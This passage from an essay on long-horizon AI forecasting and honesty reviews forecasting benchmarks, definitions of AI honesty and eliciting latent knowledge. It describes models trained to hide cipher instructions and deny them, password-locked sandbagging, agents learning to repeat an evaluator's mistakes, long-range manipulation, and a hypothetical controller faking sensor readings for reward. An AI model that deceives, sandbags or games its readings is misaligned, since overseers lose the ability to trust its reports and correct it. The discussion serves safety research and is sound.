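Both trained models did worse on long horizons, where the general model outperformed both. Training on outcomes may therefore help most with nearer events, although this evidence covers only one subject and one scoring method.

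### Accuracy over weeks and months

Tests on questions whose answers nobody knows yet are safer than backtests. *ForecastBench* (2024) introduced a continually updated test of this kind, on which language models did worse than superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. In October 2025, the best model still trailed, with a Brier score of 0.101 against the superforecasters' 0.081, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems, led by one from the company Cassi AI, were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

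Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this claim compares AI systems that keep improving with predictions superforecasters made in 2024. The Institute has to estimate how the superforecasters would have done on newer questions, and it acknowledges that this gets less reliable with time. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, but its objection is sound, and the Institute plans a new round with superforecasters. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) examines questions for which the forecasters were given the market price. As of 11 August, 442 of the 527 forecasters tested had scored worse than that price, and none had beaten it once he allowed for the number of tests. The superforecasters and Cassi's system came closest. Parity on these questions may therefore partly reflect how well both sides use a price set by other people.

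Tournament results have changed quickly. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that human professionals scored higher than bots in four successive quarters up to mid-2025. Their lead was 20 points in the last of these, but their lead in the final quarter of 2024 could have been due to chance. According to the same analysis, earlier claims that AI had matched human forecasters are doubtful because they rest on backtests. In February 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) reported that its professionals were still ahead and projected that AI would pass them by mid-2027. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that on 5 September an AI system won the platform's seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and that other AI systems came second and fifth.

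The tournament entrants were not necessarily the best human forecasters. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with a company that builds AI forecasters, compares recent AI successes in tournaments to results from exhibition matches. Still, it would be hard to argue that current AI systems are poor forecasters in general.

Almost all of this concerns the near future. The Metaculus Cup lasts four months. A system can enter ForecastBench's main ranking 50 days after it submits its forecasts, so its first ranking depends on questions that resolved within weeks. The Institute's announcement of parity doesn't separate near events from distant ones. That breakdown would be useful, because skilled forecasters can predict considerably further ahead. Hindustan Times cites a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, in which superforecasters distinguished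 events that would happen from those that wouldn't as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead.

### Beyond a year or two

Company accounts provide some of the few test results for forecasts several years ahead. *Long-Horizon Forecasting of Complete Financial Statements with Forma* (2026) tested forecasts from 1 to 20 quarters ahead. Its purpose-built model, Forma, explained 39.0% of the variation between companies in how their figures changed over one quarter, and 22.5% over five years. A random forest, a standard statistical method, was slightly better at one quarter, but Forma was better from the third quarter onward. A good record on three-month forecasts is therefore a weak reason to choose a forecaster for five-year ones.

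All but the simplest of the purpose-trained models did better than every language model in the test. Leaked knowledge of the companies' results would have helped the language models, so it can't explain why they did worse. The result favors using a separate, purpose-trained forecaster when an overseer has a measurable question, such as how much salt a field will hold, and plenty of records. It is weaker evidence about questions that no table of past figures covers.

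There is hardly any evidence about how well AI systems forecast over longer periods. Astral Codex Ten mentions one study of 25-year forecasts, but humans made them. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI forecasting company Mantic, told Hindustan Times that human judgment still has an edge over periods of years, but competent AI forecasters haven't existed for long enough to test this rigorously.

They will answer such questions anyway. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking a system from the company FutureSearch whether respiratory infections in the United States would fall by half by 2040. After five minutes it gave a probability of 7%, with an explanation that covered the number of cold viruses, the time needed for drug trials and the cost of cleaning indoor air. The explanation is sensible and as thorough as Requiem's election forecast, and the probability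 may be good, but nobody can score it before 2040 unless infections fall by half sooner.

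## What an honest answer is when the agent has no stored belief

FutureSearch's system took five minutes to produce its 7%, so it presumably worked the figure out instead of looking it up. Most definitions of honesty require a speaker to report what it believes, but they give less guidance about an agent that had no belief on the matter until somebody asked.

### Reporting, working out and finding out

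When the farmer asks the irrigation controller whether the field will still grow wheat in 15 years, the honest answer depends on what information the controller already has.

The controller may already represent the answer. Suppose its designers added a model that predicts soil conditions on any future date, and the controller uses it every night to update the chance that salt will have ruined the field by year 15. If that chance is now 90%, the controller only has to report it. It would be lying if it told the farmer that the field will be fine, or that it has no forecast.

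The agent may instead have the facts but not the conclusion. A controller built from a language model might know the yearly gain in salt and the amount that kills wheat without having combined the two. If it replies that it has no forecast, that is literally true, but the farmer will conclude that it can't help, even though a single division would give a useful answer. An honest answer here requires doing the division and reporting how uncertain the result is. With the one-year measurement described earlier, the result is 12.5 to 19 years, so the wheat may or may not survive to year 15.

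There is no sharp limit to how much work an agent should do for the person asking. A division takes almost no time, but simulating ten thousand futures might take all night, and the farmer may not want to wait. An agent that stops early can still be honest if it says what it has left out.

Finally, the controller may lack the facts. If it has only seen one season on clean soil, it can't calculate what salt does to wheat. Somebody has to drill into the soil or collect records from other fields. The controller should say that it has no reliable forecast and name what is missing. It can still offer an estimate if it explains the basis, for example that 31 of 40 nearby fields failed within 15 years and that it doesn't know how this field differs from them. It could also run its daily model forward 5,475 steps and report the result, as long as it adds that nobody has tested the model over more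 than a season.

### Honesty and accuracy

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines a lie as a statement that differs from what the speaker believes, made to get someone to accept it as true. Inaccuracy is a false belief, which a speaker can report honestly.

To measure the two separately, they first had to find out what a language model believes. They asked it about a fact three times without pressure, and for yes-or-no facts they added two indirect questions. They treated consistent answers as the model's belief, and recorded "no belief" if the answers conflicted or the model didn't know. They then gave the model a reason to state something false, such as a request for a misleading press statement, and compared what it wrote with its belief.

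They tested 30 models from early 2025 and earlier on 1,500 examples. Among ten leading models, the share of examples with a lie ranged from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. Across 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). These models are now old, and the questions were about known facts instead of forecasts, but the result shows that more knowledgeable models aren't automatically more honest.

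Other researchers treat accuracy as part of honesty. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) defines honesty as the capacity to state "what they believe and what is factually accurate", and includes declining to answer when unsure. By this definition, a controller with the wrong drainage figure is less honest than one with the right figure, even if neither conceals anything. That is unhelpful to an overseer, who needs to know whether a controller is lying and needs different training, or is mistaken and needs better data.

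The consistency test could help an overseer who suspects that a controller has no belief about year 15. The overseer could ask whether the field will grow wheat then, how much salt it will contain and whether a wheat farmer should sign a 20-year lease. Conflicting answers would suggest that the controller has no settled view. Consistent answers would be weaker evidence that it has one, because a controller could give them without a stored answer by doing the same division every time, or without knowing anything by always reassuring the farmer.

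### When "I don't know" is true

An agent can also use ignorance as an excuse. Wang and colleagues trained a version of Claude Sonnet 3.7 to follow instructions written in a simple letter-shifting cipher, and to deny knowing of any. When they asked what the secret instruction was, the model replied that it wasn't aware of one. This denial was false, because the model could follow encrypted instructions it had never seen in training.

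An overseer can look for the same kind of evidence in a controller's behavior. If the controller waters less whenever the salt reading rises, it is using information about salt, so it would be wrong to claim that it has none. But this doesn't prove that it has any information about year 15.

Sometimes the evidence is ambiguous. In another test, Wang and colleagues trained a model to do worse at mathematics unless the prompt contained a password. They then had the model write the user's next message after its own solutions. When a solution was wrong, this imagined user led the model to admit the error 77% of the time, which suggests that the model often knew the solution was wrong. But it also "admitted" errors in 40% of its correct solutions. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that such a model may have no single belief that holds in every context.

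Further training to be honest, on examples unrelated to the tests, raised the average honesty rate across the five settings from 27% to 52%, and prompts that asked for honesty raised it to 65%. The training contained no information about the answers, so it could only bring out knowledge the models already had.

Training can also discourage a true "I don't know". Suppose graders give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A controller that sees a 55% chance of the wheat surviving expects 0.55 points if it says yes and nothing if it admits that it is unsure, so it learns to say yes. If a wrong answer instead costs 3 points, a guess with probability p of being right is worth

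p − 3(1 − p)

on average, which is positive only when p is above 75%. Below that, the controller does better to say that it doesn't know.

With the Brier score, the controller can give the probability itself. If it reports 55% and that is the true chance, its expected penalty is about 0.25, compared with 0.45 if it reports 100%. But the farmer can't tell from a probability of about 50% whether the controller has good evidence on both sides or none. The controller can help by adding what could change the figure. If nobody has measured the drainage, a week of drilling might move the probability close to 0 or 100%. If the outcome depends on the weather in year 14, drilling won't change the probability much.

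Graders can also give too much credit for non-answers. Ren and colleagues' main honesty score is the share of examples without a lie, and neither evasion nor "no belief" counts as a lie, so a model that answered every question with "I don't know" would get a perfect score. To guard against this, they also report how often each model was explicitly honest, which was never more than 46% of the time.

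### Eliciting knowledge that already exists

In the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, illustrated earlier by the diamond in the vault, Christiano and colleagues want a system that never gives an answer it unambiguously "knows" to be worse than some alternative. They don't define knowledge formally, but they list signs that together would make a strong case that a system knows something. The question should have a clear meaning, and some feature of the system's computation should reliably track the relevant fact. That feature should also help the system do better on its original training task.

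These signs closely match the argument's first two premises. Nothing in the season-trained controller's computation tracks the wheat in year 15, and tracking it would have earned no reward. So if the controller outputs that the field will be fine, this is not a clear case of hidden knowledge. A method could solve the problem as Christiano and colleagues state it and still leave the farmer with a false answer.

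The paper doesn't claim that every case of knowledge shows all these signs. A controller that has the facts but not the conclusion is a borderline case, since it tracks the yearly gain in salt and the amount wheat tolerates, but not the date that follows from them. The paper also requires the system that answers questions to run in about the same time as the original. A division easily fits within that limit, but a rollout to year 15 may not.

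A researcher might find dead wheat represented inside the controller even if the controller doesn't expect the wheat to die. *two challenges for elk* points out that it is hard to tell an AI system's beliefs from its other representations. For example, a planner may simulate a disastrous schedule in order to reject it, and a controller trained on an agronomist's approval may represent what the agronomist fears.

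### One forecast, several honest answers

Friedl and colleagues formalize their definition of honesty using a causal influence diagram, a network of variables with arrows showing which ones affect which. Some variables are the agent's decisions, and one is its reward. Each question is about the value of one variable, and the honest answer is the most probable value according to the agent's own model and what it has observed.

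So the agent must always name a value and cannot answer "I don't know". Friedl and colleagues point out that a question can have other meanings, which would need other definitions of honesty. Suppose the controller assigns a 40% probability to the wheat failing after 12 years, 35% to it failing after 16 years and 25% to it failing after 24 years, and the farmer asks when it will fail.

| What the farmer might mean | Honest answer |
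|---|---|
| Is there a date you believe in? | No |
| How likely is each date? | 40%, 35% and 25% |
| How long do you expect the wheat to last, on average? | 16.4 years |
| What is your best guess? | 12 years |

Best guesses can contradict each other. If the farmer asks whether the field will still grow wheat in 15 years, the most probable answer is yes, with a probability of 35% + 25% = 60%. The controller would then honestly answer both that the wheat will fail after 12 years and that it will still be growing after 15. Probabilities are safer for decisions about the distant future, but Friedl and colleagues chose best guesses because they are simpler to analyze and because language models usually make plain statements in conversation.

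### What the impossibility theorem proves

The training problem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* is that developers can't directly reward correct answers about things they can't observe. In one example, an AI system reads weather reports of temperature, rainfall and wind speed. The developers can check its answers about those measurements, but not about whether the sun was shining.

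Friedl and colleagues first prove that an agent's honest answers are true if its observations are enough to settle the question and it performs close enough to optimally however conditions change. When its observations don't settle the question, even a capable agent can give an honest answer that is wrong. For example, a football referee who relies on assistants with 99% accuracy will occasionally make a wrong call in good faith.

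A second theorem concerns an evaluator whose mistakes the agent can learn to predict. To get the most reward, the agent has to repeat those mistakes even if it knows better, just as training on the agronomist's approval pushed the controller toward the agronomist's mistake about drainage.

The main theorem covers an evaluator who makes no mistakes during training. Suppose the agronomist asks only about tomorrow's soil moisture and this season's harvest, and always judges the answers correctly. A controller that gives its own best guess would earn the same reward on every question as one that says whatever the agronomist would believe. Their answers differ only on questions the agronomist gets wrong, such as the one about year 15. If nothing else in training favors either controller, the result may be the one that repeats the agronomist's opinion.

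The word "impossibility" in the title therefore means that no such method can guarantee honesty. The theorem doesn't give the probability of getting a dishonest agent, and it applies only to methods that judge agents by their behavior and are indifferent between equally capable ones. Developers might favor the honest agent in another way, such as by examining its internal computations, which Friedl and colleagues suggest as future work.

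The theorem can cover the future, since "wheat in year 15" can be a variable like any other. But several assumptions fit distant questions badly:

- **Agents make the best possible use of their models.** A controller with the correct salt gain and salt limit already counts as believing that the wheat will fail, before it has done the division. The definition doesn't distinguish between a stored answer and one the agent still has to work out.
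- **The agent and the developers use the same variables.** Friedl and colleagues ask what an honest answer would be about "a variable which does not map to anything in your world model". They leave this open, but it describes a controller that has no concept of salt damage.
- **The agent's decision affects nothing except its reward.** The first two results need this assumption, although the main theorem doesn't. Watering obviously affects the field. A separate forecaster comes closer to meeting the assumption, unless the farmer acts on its forecasts.

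The reassuring result is also hard to apply to year 15, because today's observations rarely determine what will happen then. The main theorem is less worrying if developers score forecasts against later measurements. In that case, an agent that predicts the evaluator's verdict has to predict the salt reading in year 15, which differs from the truth only if the sensor is wrong. But the developers still have to wait for the reading or find past cases to train on.

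### Judging one day at a time

Christiano and colleagues focus on what they call narrow elicitation, which means getting answers to questions that people already understand and that would have a clear answer for anyone who knew what was going on. One example is whether a field will grow wheat in 15 years. They describe "How good are the consequences of action A?" as far outside the scope of the narrow problem. To judge a very distant future, people might need concepts that nobody has yet, for example to decide whether an alien form of life matters morally.

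One proposal avoids the question by having people judge only short periods. Suppose an AI system can lock a door or leave it open. You ask it about the two versions of yourself who would exist 24 hours later, one for each action, and learn that one of them missed a meal. You pick the version you would rather trust with later decisions. That person then chooses the next delegate in the same way, and so on. After many rounds, the AI system picks the action it predicts the last delegate would like best. Nobody has to evaluate the distant future until they have lived long enough to understand it.

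Small mistakes could add up along the chain, but Christiano and colleagues consider this unavoidable. People already rely on their future selves, and each day's choices affect who they will be the next day.

Salt is a difficult case for this proposal. One day of watering adds about 1.4 kilograms of salt per hectare, and wheat tolerates 7,500. The person who judges that day sees a healthy crop, and so does nearly everyone later in the chain. Somebody who eventually inherits a dead field will wish the controller had watered less years before. Christiano and colleagues want the AI system to take such regrets into account, although they say this makes the scheme much more complicated. The system then has to predict what a person will say 5,475 days from now, which requires the distant forecast that the scheme was supposed to make unnecessary.

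They don't expect an AI system to predict distant people's opinions in any detail. It only needs to keep people safe and preserve their options, so they can decide later. On the farm, this would mean keeping the soil usable. But the controller can't do that reliably unless it knows that salt can make soil unusable.

The scheme also depends on the conditional questions described at the start. Christiano and colleagues think a system could plausibly answer them only because long-horizon planners must already consider such possibilities, at least implicitly. This is convincing for a planner that simulates people's reactions step by step. But an agent could also consider them implicitly through a value function, which can guide good decisions for decades without representing what anyone will say. Even a far-sighted agent may therefore have no stored answer to these questions.

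Christiano and colleagues are themselves cautious about the claim. They expect conditional questions to be fairly easy when an AI system is only comparing its own actions, but much harder when the future depends on the choices of other agents, including later copies of the system. They think this could remain an open problem even if somebody solves narrow elicitation.

The irrigation controller's weekly rollouts cover only the first seven delegates in the chain, and it has no reason to consider the rest.

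### Accidents and intended harm

A defender of short-horizon agents could reply that an agent that can't predict distant effects can't aim at them either. Any effects its actions have on the world in 15 years would then be accidental, and an overseer would have less need of its answers about that period.

The reply relies on Barak and Edelman's distinction between systems that have only short-term goals and systems that plan their own long-term strategies. They find the same difference between human jobs. An architect produces a design that others can judge on its merits, whereas the head of a company chooses a strategy for its long-term benefits.

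An example from Christiano and colleagues shows what long-term planning makes possible. A brilliant marketer who wants the world to contain as many paperclips as possible chooses a ten-second advertisement for you to watch. Five years later you decide that paperclips are wonderful and devote your time to making them. You can look back and find nothing wrong with how you reached this conclusion. To choose that advertisement, the marketer had to compare the effects of many advertisements over five years. An agent rewarded for today's clicks, and unable to predict anything later, could not have chosen it for that purpose.

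The reply is right about this case, but a short-horizon agent wouldn't be much use in protecting you from a marketer who plans further ahead. Christiano and colleagues suggest a defense that doesn't require anyone to understand the manipulation. The AI system considers all the advertisements you might have seen, which looked equally harmless beforehand. It finds that after almost any other one, you would have thought a life of making paperclips a bad outcome, so your actual conclusion is suspect. This comparison requires predicting your opinions five years ahead, at least roughly, which a short-horizon agent can't do.

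Salt shows a more basic weakness in the reply. Nobody intends to ruin the field, but the wheat dies because every day's watering adds 1.4 kilograms of salt per hectare, and the total reaches 7,500 after 15 years. If each day's watering were equally likely to add or remove that much salt, the accidental effects would mostly cancel out, and the typical change over the same period would be only about 100 kilograms per hectare. If a company sells the same controller to a thousand farms with similar drainage, it will ruin them all at about the same time.

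Accidents are still easier to deal with in one respect, because a controller that doesn't aim to ruin the field has no reason to hide the salt readings or resist a change of schedule. An overseer who measures the soil once a year can discover the problem without the controller's help.

Some cases fall in between. A controller might flush only the soil around its sensor because a low reading earns reward today. It produces the false reading on purpose, but ruins the field as a side effect, and the yearly measurements will no longer reveal the damage. If developers discover such tricks years later and train against them, the training could teach the controller to stop. It could also make things worse by favoring controllers that look further ahead and avoid only the tricks that somebody would eventually notice.

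Christiano and colleagues also discuss a slow harm that nobody intends. People are adapted to a certain kind of air. Suppose a slight change in the air does no obvious damage but impairs their judgment over the years, too slowly for an observer to notice. The comparison that exposed the advertisement would give the wrong result here, because most possible atmospheres would be harmful and the healthy one would look like the suspicious exception. The same could happen on the farm if most of the watering schedules under consideration ruined the soil.

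For such cases, they suggest keeping people in conditions like those humans are adapted to, and making changes slowly. A farmer could tell the controller to keep the soil's salt within the range where wheat has grown well. The controller would need only today's reading and old records, so it could protect the field without a forecast for year 15. But somebody would first have to know that salt is one of the things to keep in range.
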